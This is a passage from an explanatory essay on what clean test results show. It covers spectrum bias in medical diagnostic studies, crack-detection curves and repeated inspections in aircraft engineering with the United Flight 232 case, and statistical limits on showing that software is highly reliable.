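That is probably only part of the explanation. The later tests detected only 65% to 77% of cancers even at stage D, so a sample of only advanced cases would not normally produce 97%. Chance can't account for much either, since a test with a sensitivity of 82% would find at least 35 of 36 cancers less than 1% of the time. Differences in laboratory technique and in the level that counted as raised must have mattered too. LeBel and colleagues gained 17 percentage points by changing the method, and they saw no link between tumour stage and CEA level, although other groups did.

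The results also depended on which people without cancer were tested. In the study by LeBel and colleagues, about three quarters of the patients with inflamed bowels and no sign of cancer tested positive. Another group tested 41 patients with colitis and found only one positive, in a patient who turned out to have cancer. LeBel's patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of the other group's were outpatients. In *CEA (Carcinoembryonic Antigen)*, an expert panel later rejected the test for screening because it could not distinguish localised tumours from benign disorders. Doctors still use CEA after confirming a cancer, mainly to judge the patient's prospects.

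### Distance from the cut-off

Suppose that CEA levels average 2 units in healthy people, 4 in people with early cancer and 6 in people with advanced cancer, and that the levels in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Doctors call a result positive if the level is above a chosen cut-off.

| Cut-off | Healthy people who test negative | Early cancers found | Advanced cancers found |
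|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 84% | 84% | 99.9% |

With the cut-off at 4, researchers who tested only healthy people and people with advanced cancer would think they had a nearly perfect test. A clean result would multiply the odds of advanced cancer by 0.02 but the odds of early cancer by 0.51. The researchers would see no reason to lower the cut-off, because that would find only another 2% of advanced cancers and cause many more false alarms. The real test involved the same trade-off. When Laurence and Neville counted only levels above 40 ng/ml, which almost always meant cancer, the share of localised colon cancers that qualified fell from 45% to 12%. Levels slightly below 40 ng/ml were common in people with inflamed bowels.

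Measurement error has the same effect when a disease is defined by a threshold. Doctors diagnose diabetes if a person's fasting blood sugar is at least 7.0 mmol/L. A small error can turn a true 7.1 into a 6.9 but can't turn a 12 into a 6.9, so a test mostly misses people whose true value is close to the threshold. When Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this and shifted the whole population towards healthier values, a larger share of the people with the disease lay just above the threshold, and sensitivity fell. Over the range they tried, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30 percentage points and the likelihood ratios varied tenfold. They also simulated two well-separated groups, as in a study that recruits patients from a hospital and healthy volunteers from the community. With 20% of people diseased in both cases, sensitivity was 98% for the separated groups and 85% for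 the single population.

(A person with a blood sugar of 7.1 is not much worse off than one with 6.9, so missing a borderline case of diabetes may do little harm. An early cancer is different, because it can grow into an advanced one.)

Usher-Smith and colleagues also imagine a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infections of the nose and throat. One report, on 40 infected hospital patients and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another, on the general population, gives 72% and 92%. If the chance of infection before testing is 10%, a positive result raises it to 78% by the first report and 50% by the second. A negative result, which the article doesn't work out, lowers it to 0.3% by the first report and 3.3% by the second, a proportionally much larger difference.

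Nearly all of that tenfold difference comes from the sensitivity. Lowering specificity from 97% to 92% raises the negative likelihood ratio by about 5%, while lowering sensitivity from 97% to 72% multiplies it by more than nine. A reader deciding how far to trust a clean result should therefore look first at how the researchers chose the sick patients. Using unusually healthy volunteers mostly distorts the meaning of a positive result.

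### The urinary dipstick

A urinary dipstick changes colour when urine contains nitrite, which many bacteria produce, or signs of white blood cells. Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, studied 366 consecutive adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic whose urine the clinicians wanted to test for infection. Before the tests, the clinicians wrote down each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory staff who didn't know these estimates then tested the urine with the dipstick and cultured it for bacteria. A patient counted as infected if the culture showed more than 100,000 bacteria per millilitre.

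The sensitivities are from Lachs and colleagues, and the specificities are from Bergus (1995), *Probabilistic Aspects of Medical Testing*. The last two rows follow from these figures.

| | Clinician's estimate above 50% (107 patients) | Clinician's estimate 50% or less (259 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 56% |
| Specificity | 42% | 78% |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.19 | 0.56 |
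| Posterior after a clean result, from a prior of 50% | 16% | 36% |

The two groups are most fairly compared at a prior of 50%, where they meet, but most patients have priors further from 50%. After a clean dipstick, someone with typical symptoms and a prior of 75% still has a 36% chance of infection, so the doctor can't rule it out even though the sensitivity is 92%. Someone with vague symptoms and a prior of 10% has a 5.9% chance. If the doctor used the first group's likelihood ratio for this second patient, they would get 2.1%, about a third of the correct figure.

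The dipstick turned positive more often in patients with typical symptoms, whether or not the culture showed an infection. In both groups, its sensitivity exceeds its false-alarm rate by 34 percentage points. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence against infection in patients with typical symptoms, but a positive result is weaker evidence of infection. It multiplies the odds by 1.6, compared with 2.5 in the other group.

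The 56% estimate is uncertain. Its published 95% range is 3% to 79%, but the 3% looks like a misprint, since a range around 56% that ends at 79% would normally start near 30%. A range from about 30% to 79% would mean the estimate was based on only about 20 infected patients.

The culture may also have been wrong. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, explain that an imperfect reference test can make a good test look insensitive, especially where the disease is rare. Some people carry bacteria in their urine without being ill, and some samples pick up bacteria from the skin. Suppose half of the positive cultures in the low-probability group came from uninfected patients like these, and the dipstick was positive in 22% of them, as in other uninfected patients. A dipstick that found 92% of real infections would then appear to find (92% + 22%)/2,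 or 57%. If so, most of the patients the dipstick appeared to miss had no infection to treat, and a clean result is more reassuring than the table suggests.

More recent studies don't settle the matter. *Reevaluating the true diagnostic accuracy of dipstick tests* allows for errors in the culture and estimates the sensitivity of the white-cell part of the strip at 98%. But it uses a latent class model, the type of calculation that made the hearing tests look far too accurate. *Sensitivity of the dipstick in detecting bacteremic urinary tract infections* reports that the dipstick was positive in 96.9% of elderly hospital patients whose infection had reached the blood, compared with an earlier estimate of 82% for older people with presumed infections. Both explanations predict a higher figure for these patients, because infections that reach the blood are more severe and their diagnosis is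 more certain.

### Patients left out of the count

Researchers can also get the wrong patients by accident, if a clean result makes a patient less likely to enter the study. Bergus gives an example in which only a dangerous biopsy can show for certain whether a patient has a disease. Of 200 people, 100 test positive, and doctors biopsy all of them and find the disease in 80. The other 100 test negative, and doctors biopsy only 20 of them and find the disease in 10. If researchers count only the patients who had a biopsy, the sensitivity is 80/90, or 89%. But if the 20 were typical of the people who tested negative, 50 of those 100 people had the disease, including 40 who were never biopsied. The sensitivity is then 80/130, or 62%.

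Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe an extreme case, a study of 1,366 children in which pain in the lower right of the belly had a sensitivity of 96% for appendicitis. But surgeons had removed the appendix of every child in the study, and they rarely operate on a child without that pain. The study would therefore have left out most children who had appendicitis without it.

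Researchers can instead follow up the patients who tested negative and see who falls ill. This is safer for the patients but has its own errors. If a missed case heals by itself, the negative result looks correct and the estimated sensitivity is too high. The estimate is too low if researchers count a disease as missed when it became detectable only after the test.

A study can also overstate a test's sensitivity by leaving out unclear results. In two studies with a total of 146 patients, emergency doctors using bedside ultrasound found every blood clot in the leg. In a third study, of 183 consecutive patients, doctors had to answer yes or no even when the scan was ambiguous, and they found 70% of the clots. Newman and Kohn suspect that the first two studies left out the ambiguous scans. With the third study's sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 89%, a clean scan multiplies the odds of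 a clot by 0.34, whereas the earlier results seemed to show that a clean scan ruled one out.

Some studies also give a misleading prior probability of disease. Kohn and colleagues describe a study in which researchers compared 63 patients who had a spinal abscess with 126 who had back pain for other reasons. Of the patients without the three classic symptoms, 32% had an abscess. That figure is high mostly because the researchers chose two comparison patients for each case, so a third of the whole sample had an abscess.

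### How large the error is

The typical size of spectrum bias is hard to give. Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* cites a review of meta-analyses that measured it with the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. This ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy volunteers as in studies of ordinary patients. If a test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, a distortion of that size would make both look like 90% and the negative likelihood ratio look like 0.11 instead of 0.25.

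But the 95% range for the 4.9 runs from 0.6 to 37, so these data alone do not establish that the comparison exaggerates accuracy. Other designs that recruited sick and healthy people separately gave about the same results as studies of ordinary patients. Studies that did not take patients consecutively overstated the odds ratio by 50%, which would make the 80% look like 83%. The mechanism is well understood and the individual examples are convincing, but a general correction factor would be little better than a guess.

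Doctors also can't predict from how common a disease is whether a test's sensitivity will be higher or lower. Usher-Smith and colleagues say that sensitivity will typically be lower where a disease is rarer. The dipstick fits this pattern, and iron deficiency probably does too. Iron deficiency is both more common and more severe in Tanzania than in the United States, so paleness should be a more sensitive sign of it there. Newman and Kohn point out that the opposite can happen with prostate cancer. Where many men have a blood test for it, doctors diagnose more cancers, but the extra ones are often too small to feel, so the sensitivity of a physical examination appears lower.

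A comparison of two tests on the same patients is often more robust than either test's score. Newman and Kohn describe a contest in which machine-learning programs looked for breast cancer in 129 images of lymph nodes. The best program did better than 11 pathologists who had about two hours for all the slides. The published report gives little information about the patients, so the scores might not carry over to another hospital. But easy slides would have helped the pathologists too. The ranking would reverse elsewhere only if these slides were unusually hard for people and easy for programs, but a pathologist who spent 30 hours on them got almost all of them right.

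### Separate figures for separate groups

Mulherin and Miller argued in 2002 for the term "spectrum effect" instead of "bias", because sensitivity really does differ between groups of patients, and Usher-Smith and colleagues agree. On this view, the dipstick's 92% and 56% can both be correct, and the mistake is to use one group's figure for the other. Researchers should report separate results for each group, or fit a statistical model that predicts a test's performance from the patient's characteristics. For example, a positive exercise test multiplies the odds of coronary artery disease by 17 in people with normal or low blood pressure, but only by 3.8 in people with high blood pressure. A doctor can measure the patient's blood pressure and use the figure for that group.

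This is a good remedy when doctors can tell which group a patient belongs to before the test, as they can from the symptoms of a urinary infection. They can't tell the stage of a cancer that nobody has found, so the relevant sensitivity for a clean CEA test is an average over the stages of the cancers that people might have without knowing it. Suppose a hospital's bowel cancer patients are 10% stage A, 20% B, 30% C and 40% D. With Patient.info's figures, the test would find 45% of their cancers. If undiscovered cancers in the general population are instead 50% stage A, 30% B, 15% C and 5% D, it would find 19%. The second mix matters for screening, but it is much harder to measure because doctors have not found those cancers.

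Doctors can still give a separate answer for each stage. By the same figures, a clean test multiplies the odds of a stage D cancer by about 0.35 and the odds of a stage A cancer by about 0.97, so it is some evidence against a cancer that has spread but almost none against one that has just begun.

Checking a test against separate answers also requires deciding which problems count. Newman and Kohn describe an ultrasound sign, a missing nasal bone, that doctors look for in fetuses at 13 weeks. The sign was present in 229 of 333 fetuses with Down syndrome, a sensitivity of 69%. The researchers had left out 295 fetuses with other chromosomal abnormalities, of which only 95 had the sign. Including them lowers the sensitivity to 52%, which is the relevant figure for parents deciding whether to have a more invasive test for any chromosomal abnormality.

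Splitting patients into groups also leaves fewer cases in each, as the dipstick's range for the low-probability group shows. Researchers can't do it at all when they have no confirmed cases of the kind they are worried about, and people who test AI audits on problems they planted themselves face the same difficulty. Otherwise, the best protection is to recruit patients as they arrive, before anyone knows who is ill, in the kind of clinic or screening programme that will use the test. Researchers then have to establish the true diagnosis for everyone, or at least for a random sample of those who test negative. When a disease is rare, this can mean examining thousands of healthy people to find a few missed cases, which helps explain why researchers so often start with patients whose diagnosis they already know.

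## Cracks that remain after an aircraft engine is inspected

An aircraft inspection finds long cracks more often than short ones, just as a blood test finds advanced cancers more often than early ones. Engineers can measure this in more detail than doctors usually can, because they can put cracks into parts on purpose. They describe an inspection by its probability-of-detection curve, which gives the sensitivity for each size of crack. They can also use the curve to work out which cracks an inspection is likely to miss. A crack that remains after a clean inspection is probably harder to detect than the average crack was before it. This shift, known here as enrichment, makes a second inspection of the same kind less useful than the first.

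### Measuring the curve

Harding and Hugo describe the usual detection trial in *Guidelines for Interpretation of Published Data on Probability of Detection* (2011), which they wrote for the Australian defence department. Technicians inspect a large set of specimens, and only the organisers know the location and length of each crack. Each crack counts as a hit or a miss, and a statistician fits a smooth curve to the results. The specimens have deliberately made cracks, except in a few fields, such as turbine discs, where enough retired parts with real cracks are available.

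One common formula for the curve is

sensitivity at size a = 1 − 1 / [1 + (a/m)^b]

where m is the size that inspectors find half the time and b sets how steeply the curve rises. Amirafshari and Kolios (2022), in *Estimation of weld defects size distributions, rates and probability of detections*, list the values that the certification company DNV recommends for surface inspections of offshore welds. In normal working conditions, m is 0.45 mm and b is 0.9, and sensitivity reaches 90% at 5.2 mm. In good conditions it reaches 90% at 1.9 mm, but under water or in poor conditions only at 13.3 mm.

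Engineers often reduce the curve to one number, the crack size for which a trial has demonstrated "90% detection with 95% confidence". The 90% is the sensitivity at that size, so inspectors may still miss one such crack in ten. The 95% allows for luck in the trial. Suppose technicians inspect 29 cracks of the same size and find them all. If the true sensitivity were only 90%, they would find all 29 less than 5% of the time, so the result just meets the standard. If they missed one, they would need a trial of 46 cracks to meet it. In *Reliability After Inspection* (1973), Davidson of NASA gives the example of a trial in which inspectors find 45 of 50 flaws. The best estimate of sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence range runs from 78% to 97%, and Davidson recommends working with 78%.

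Bismut and Straub, in *A unified model of inspection and monitoring quality*, cite an early account that calls the choice of 90% and 95% arbitrary. For safety, the resulting crack size has to be the largest that a technician might miss. Engineers sometimes call it the "minimum detectable" crack, which Harding and Hugo point out could mean the smallest crack that a technician might find.

### The sizes of the missed cracks

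Let f(a) be the share of cracks that have size a before the inspection, and D(a) the sensitivity at that size. The overall sensitivity, s, is the sum of f(a)D(a) over all sizes. It therefore depends on the mix of cracks as well as on the method, which is how spectrum bias arises in medical tests. Cracks that have size a and escape detection make up a share f(a)[1 − D(a)] of all cracks. These shares add up to 1 − s, so dividing by 1 − s gives the sizes of the missed cracks:

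share of size a among missed cracks = f(a)[1 − D(a)] / (1 − s)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to sizes. (Amirafshari and Kolios use its mirror image, f(a)D(a)/s, for the flaws that inspectors do find. By fitting it to the records of two shipyards, they estimate both the yards' detection curves and the true sizes of their flaws.)

The next table uses DNV's curve for normal conditions and an invented mix of four sizes.

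| Crack size | Share before | Sensitivity | Share × miss probability | Share among missed cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 40% | 52% | 0.191 | 56% |
| 1 mm | 30% | 67% | 0.098 | 29% |
| 2 mm | 20% | 79% | 0.041 | 12% |
| 5 mm | 10% | 90% | 0.010 | 3% |

The fourth column adds up to 0.34, so the overall sensitivity is 66%. A second inspection of the same kind would be only slightly less sensitive, finding 61% of the cracks that the first one missed.

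### Repeating the inspection

The drop is much larger when some flaws are very hard to find. Suppose an inspection has a 95% chance of finding each of the easier flaws, which make up 90% of the total, and a 10% chance of finding each of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 86.5%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 flaws over four inspections, assuming each inspection misses flaws of a given type at random.

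| Inspection | Flaws present | Share that are hard to find | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 865 | 86.5% |
| 2 | 135 | 67% | 52 | 38% |
| 3 | 83 | 97% | 10 | 12% |
| 4 | 73 | 99.8% | 7 | 10% |

The first inspection misses 45 of the 900 easy flaws and 90 of the 100 hard ones, so two thirds of the flaws that remain are hard. If v is the variance of the sensitivity from flaw to flaw, the second inspection has a sensitivity of

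s − v / (1 − s)

Here v is 0.065, so the sensitivity falls by 48 percentage points to 38%. The termite dog's repeated visits lost value for the same mathematical reason, although the spread in that case came from the owner's uncertainty about one dog. The spread here comes from real differences between flaws, so an engineer who knows the detection curve perfectly still faces the same drop.

For a part with a 1% prior probability of containing one flaw, a clean inspection lowers the probability to 0.14% and a second lowers it to 0.08%. An engineer who assumed an 86.5% chance of detection both times would get 0.02% after the second inspection.

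The falling yield can also mislead, as it did with the wary pigs. Finding 865 flaws in one round and 52 in the next suggests that about three are left, but 83 remain. A third round would find ten, which would show that the estimate was too low.

A single point on the curve can also hide differences between cracks. The damage-tolerance handbook on the website of AFGROW, a program for calculating crack growth, defines the probability of detection at a given size as the proportion of all cracks of that size that representative inspectors will detect. A figure of 90% could mean that inspectors have a 90% chance of finding each crack, or that they cannot find one crack in ten because of its position or shape. Two inspections would both miss 1% of cracks in the first case and at least 10% in the second. Organisers can tell these cases apart by having several technicians inspect the same specimens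 and checking whether they miss the same cracks.

### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 was flying from Denver to Chicago when the disc that held the fan blades of its tail engine broke apart. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could steer only by varying the power of the other two engines. The aircraft crashed as they tried to land at Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 of the 296 people aboard died, one of them a month later.

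The US National Transportation Safety Board's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) traces the failure to a small region of the titanium that had absorbed too much nitrogen while molten and had become hard and brittle, a defect called a hard alpha inclusion. It cracked during the disc's first flights, and the crack grew for 17 years. In that time, workshops removed the disc six times and inspected it with fluorescent penetrant, a dyed oil that seeps into surface cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. All six inspections were clean. The last was in early 1988, 760 flights before the crash.

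At the time of the inspection, the crack was about 12 mm long. The investigators found a discoloured patch of that length on the broken surface, which they attributed to the inspection process. General Electric, which made the engine, calculated the crack's growth and got nearly the same length. United calculated that the crack had been smaller, but the NTSB thought United's assumptions were unrealistic. Chemicals like those in the penetrant fluid were also on the broken surface, so the fluid had evidently entered the crack.

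A 12 mm crack should have been easy to find. The Royal Australian Air Force treats 3 mm cracks as reliably detectable with one common type of penetrant inspection, according to Harding and Hugo's *Review of Literature on Probability of Detection for Liquid Penetrant Nondestructive Testing* (2011).

The NTSB could not establish why the inspector missed the crack, but offered several possible explanations. The crack was on the inner surface of the disc's central hole. The disc hung from a cable through this hole, and the cable covered part of the surface, so the inspector had to jerk the disc round to treat and view all of it, and may not have done so. Powder falling from the cable may have covered the crack. The inspector may also have given the hole only a quick look, because inspections rarely found anything there.

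The NTSB thinks the crack was large enough that inspectors could normally have detected it at several of the earlier inspections too, although the unusual metal around its origin may have made it harder to see. If three inspections each had an independent 90% chance of finding it, all three would miss it only one time in a thousand. A shared cause is more plausible, and five of the six inspections took place in the same United workshop. Suppose there was a 2% chance that something about the workshop's routine would hide a crack in that position every time. After three misses, the probability of such a cause would be about 95%.

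This accident alone cannot show that penetrant inspections usually perform worse in workshops than in trials. Like the search for Flight 447, it is a biased sample, because a disc does not break in service if an inspector finds its crack first. The working conditions are better evidence. The NTSB notes that inspectors generally worked alone, with little supervision and few checks on human error.

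They also had little reason to expect a crack, since nobody had reported cracking in this type of disc. The prior and the sensitivity are separate numbers in the formula for the posterior, but a low prior can lower the sensitivity if people look less carefully for something they never find. The same concern came up after a Delta Air Lines engine broke apart during take-off at Pensacola, Florida, in 1996. NTSB's *Uncontained Engine Failure, Delta Air Lines Flight 1288* (1998) discusses low expectations and reduced vigilance among the human factors behind a missed crack.

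After Flight 232, the NTSB recommended a "second set of eyes" for critical parts. A second inspector would help if the first was tired or careless, but if both looked at the disc without turning it on its cable, they would probably miss the same crack. General Electric made a more specific change by adding an eddy-current test, which detects cracks electrically, for the disc's central hole.

### Using a published curve

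Harding and Hugo say that a trial's results are "strictly applicable only to the exact conditions" and types of defect in the trial. To apply them elsewhere, an engineer must judge that the new conditions will not make the inspection less sensitive. Harding and Hugo suggest asking how closely the trial's method, material and defects match those of the new job, which causes of missed defects the trial counted, who ran it and why, and what the published account leaves out.

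The causes of a miss are especially important in a case like Flight 232. Some trials measure only whether the equipment responds to a crack when the technician uses it correctly in the right place. If the equipment responds 95% of the time, but technicians examine the critical surface properly only 80% of the time, the sensitivity in the workshop is 76%. Some organisers also discard misses caused by a technician inspecting the wrong part or following the wrong procedure. The 95% confidence level does not account for these errors by technicians, because it allows only for the limited number of cracks in the trial.

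Other problems tend to make published curves too favourable. Some researchers refer to "cracks" when they tested machined notches. Equipment makers may run a trial on the same specimens they used to develop the equipment. Technicians in a trial can turn up the sensitivity of their instruments because they face no penalty for false alarms. They also see far more defects than in routine work, which presumably keeps them alert.

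In some trials on retired parts, the organisers never cut the parts open, and assume that the technicians together found every crack. Suppose there are 100 cracks, the method can't detect 20 of them, and each technician finds 90% of the other 80. If the technicians together find all 80, the organisers will report a sensitivity of 90%. The true figure is 72%, because their count leaves out the 20 cracks that the method can't detect, which are the kind that remain after a clean inspection.

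If a publication doesn't mention such problems, Harding and Hugo advise assuming that sensitivity will be lower in the field. They also acknowledge that trials are so expensive that many procedures never get one, and engineers rely on experience and accepted values instead. These values may still be correct. Australian researchers could not find enough evidence for the accepted figure of 0.5 mm for one magnetic method, but their own trial supported it.

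US military guidance for airframes has a more cautious default. Away from holes, engineers should assume that a crack half an inch (12.7 mm) long remains after an inspection, unless someone has shown that the procedure finds smaller ones. The crack in the Flight 232 disc was slightly shorter than that when the last inspector missed it.

### When the remaining cracks are dangerous

Enrichment may do little harm if the cracks that are hard to find are also the least dangerous. In the two-type example, if each hard-to-find crack is only a tenth as likely to cause an accident as an easy-to-find one, the inspection finds 86.5% of the cracks but removes 94% of the danger. If each hard-to-find crack is instead five times as likely to cause an accident, the inspection removes only 65% of the danger.

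Small surface cracks are mostly of the less dangerous kind, because they need time to grow and become easier to find as they do. An approach called damage tolerance relies on this. Engineers assume that the part still contains the largest crack the inspection could have missed, and calculate how many flights it would take to grow until the part fails. They then schedule the next inspection after a fraction of that time, typically half under US standards and a third under a British military one. If a crack would take 3,000 flights to cause a failure, the British rule requires inspections after 1,000 and 2,000 flights. If the first has a 95% chance of finding the crack and the second has a 98% chance, the chance that both miss it is 0.1%. This assumes that the misses are unrelated, which they probably were not on Flight 232.

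The Flight 232 disc also had no inspection schedule based on crack growth. General Electric had calculated that a flawless disc would last at least 54,000 flights without cracking, and the regulator approved the disc for a third of that, 18,000 flights. This disc had a flaw and broke after 15,503. Workshops inspected it only when they had taken the fan apart, and six years passed between the last two inspections.

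After the accident, the regulator ordered ultrasonic tests of similar discs while they were still in the engines. General Electric estimated that the smallest crack the test could detect in the most highly stressed corner was 5 mm, and that such a crack would cause a failure after about 650 more flights. The regulator allowed up to 500 flights between tests, which left a much thinner margin than a limit of half the 650 flights would have. It allowed this only until workshops could remove the discs for a more thorough test.

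Flaws inside the metal are more worrying, because they can be dangerous and hard to find even when nobody has hidden them. The titanium's maker tested the metal for the Flight 232 disc with ultrasound, and General Electric tested the disc again when it was partly machined. Nearly all the hard alpha inclusions that manufacturers had found this way came with large voids, which reflect sound well. Inclusions without voids are much harder to detect, so they would make up a larger share of the inclusions in discs that passed. The NTSB thinks the inclusion in the Flight 232 disc was probably of this kind. Another disc, which according to records came from the same batch of titanium, also passed in 1971, but tests after the crash found a similar inclusion in it.

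In addition to the ultrasonic inspection, General Electric etched the disc with acid, which reveals abnormal metal at the surface. It did this before the final machining, which removed about 4 mm from the wall of the central hole. The NTSB concluded that the flaw would have been apparent if the company had etched the finished disc.

A second inspection method can find cracks that the first misses, but people still have to interpret its results correctly. After an engine failure on United Airlines Flight 1175, NTSB (2021) traced a broken fan blade to a crack that began on the wall of its internal cavity, where penetrant applied to the outside could not have reached it at first. Inspectors had also used thermal acoustic imaging, in which sound heats cracks. It had given a signal at that spot in 2010 and 2015, but the 2015 record carries the note "paint", and the blade went back into service.

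If no method can reach some areas of a part, inspecting the rest better helps only up to a point. Davidson considers parts that average one randomly placed flaw each, where inspectors can examine only 75% of each part. Even if they found every flaw in that 75%, a part that passed would still have a 22% chance of containing one in the rest. Davidson concludes that the surest way to have a reliable part after inspection is to start with a reliable part.

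Titanium producers have melted the metal three times instead of twice to dissolve more of the inclusions, but some may remain. In 1983 a compressor disc made from triple-melted titanium broke up because of a hard alpha inclusion after only 256 flights, which left little time to find the crack.

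## Software that has run without failure

Unlike a crack, a programmer's mistake is there from the first day and doesn't grow. It causes a failure only when the program receives an input that it handles wrongly, which may happen every day or once in a century. Engineers can test the program on inputs like those it will receive in use, and if it never fails, they have a clean result. The chance that such a test reveals a mistake depends on how often the program would fail in use, which the engineers don't know.

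Some safety software acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. If a program fails on a share p of demands, the chance that n independent tests reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A thousand tests would almost certainly expose a program that fails on one demand in 100. The chance falls to 63% if the program fails on one demand in 1,000, and to 0.1% if it fails on one in a million.

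### The rule of three

Engineers who don't know p can ask how large it could be before a clean record becomes very surprising. If "very surprising" means a chance of 5%, the limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. If 300 patients have had an operation and none has died of it, the risk of death could still be as high as 1%.

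For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that handles 4,602 demands without failure. Engineers can then be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

This confidence takes no account of the prior, so it is not a posterior probability. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a program fails on one demand in 100 and a 10% chance that it never fails. After 300 clean tests, they should still think there is a 31% chance that it fails on one demand in 100.

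### A billion hours

The most often quoted target for equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 × 10^9 hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The target is less strict than it sounds, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*).

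In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in 10^9 chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years. Testing faster than real time helps if inputs are rare. If a system receives one input a month, testing 1.14 million years of inputs at a tenth of a second each would take 16 days. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little waiting time to cut.

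Engineers can also have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 10^5 hours, independently of the others, two will fail together about once in 10^10 hours. But *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows that testing cannot confirm this independence. If two versions failed together once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute the excess to inputs that are hard for every programmer.

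Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, as repeated crack inspections do, because most of the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

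### Even odds of another clean period

The Bayesian calculation leads to much the same conclusion. If a program fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). Littlewood and Strigini represent near ignorance by treating every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the posterior density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging e^(−λt) over this distribution gives

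chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another million is only about 0.1%. For even odds of 10^9 hours without failure, the engineers would need to have already observed 10^9 failure-free hours.

The exact odds depend on which prior is used to represent ignorance. A prior proportional to 1/√λ, another common choice, would make the chance 71% instead of 50%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when nothing has failed yet. But the difference between 50% and 71% hardly matters when the available testing is thousands of times too short.

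A much stronger prior would change the result, but the result would then come almost entirely from the prior. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers test a program for 1,000 hours without failure and want to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. With one prior that gives this answer, they must have put the chance at 46% before the test began.

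Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that the quality of the design could justify such a prior. If a company's methods have produced ten sufficiently reliable programs in ten attempts, and nobody knew anything about the methods beforehand, the chance that the next program will also be reliable enough is only 11/12, or 92%. That calculation assumes that the new program is like the old ones and that all ten are known to have been reliable enough.

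Aviation regulators set no numerical target for software errors in their guidelines, because the available methods could not show that a program met one. They prescribed good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this practice could not provide the assurance that the rest of the safety analysis required.

### Programs that may have no faults

The priors above give no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Yet a simple program may have no faults, in which case it will never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good design practice provides evidence that a program has no faults. Careful checking and mathematical proof aim to remove every fault, so they can raise the probability that none is left, but they give no direct reason to expect one failure in 10^9 hours instead of one in 10^7.

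Even a modest probability that software has no faults can be very useful. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) considers a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will handle them all, engineers could try to show that it fails on at most one demand in 100,000. They could instead show that it has a 90% chance of having no faults, which would be enough by itself, even if the system faced a million demands. A regulator would probably also want some assurance about the other 10%, because a faulty program might fail on one demand in 100.

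A clean record raises the probability that the software has no faults. Suppose this probability starts at 50% and a faulty version would fail on one demand in 1,000. After 1,000 clean demands the probability is 73%, and after 5,000 it is 99.3%. But if a faulty version would fail on only one demand in a million, 5,000 clean demands raise the probability only to 50.1%. Engineers therefore need to know how often a faulty version would fail, and they have little evidence about that.

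### The worst prior that fits

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the parts of the prior that they can defend. The method then finds which of the priors that fit those statements gives the worst answer to a particular question.

Strigini and Povyakalo solve the simplest case, in which the assessor states only the probability that the program has no faults. Suppose that probability is 50%, the program has passed 1,000 tests, and the question is whether it will handle the next 1,000 demands.

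The first step is to show that the worst prior gives all faulty programs the same failure rate. If some failed less often than others, they would be more likely to pass the test, so a faulty program that had passed would be expected to fail less often than the average faulty program. If all faulty programs instead had a single failure rate that gave the same overall chance of passing, a pass would not lower the failure rate expected of a faulty program.

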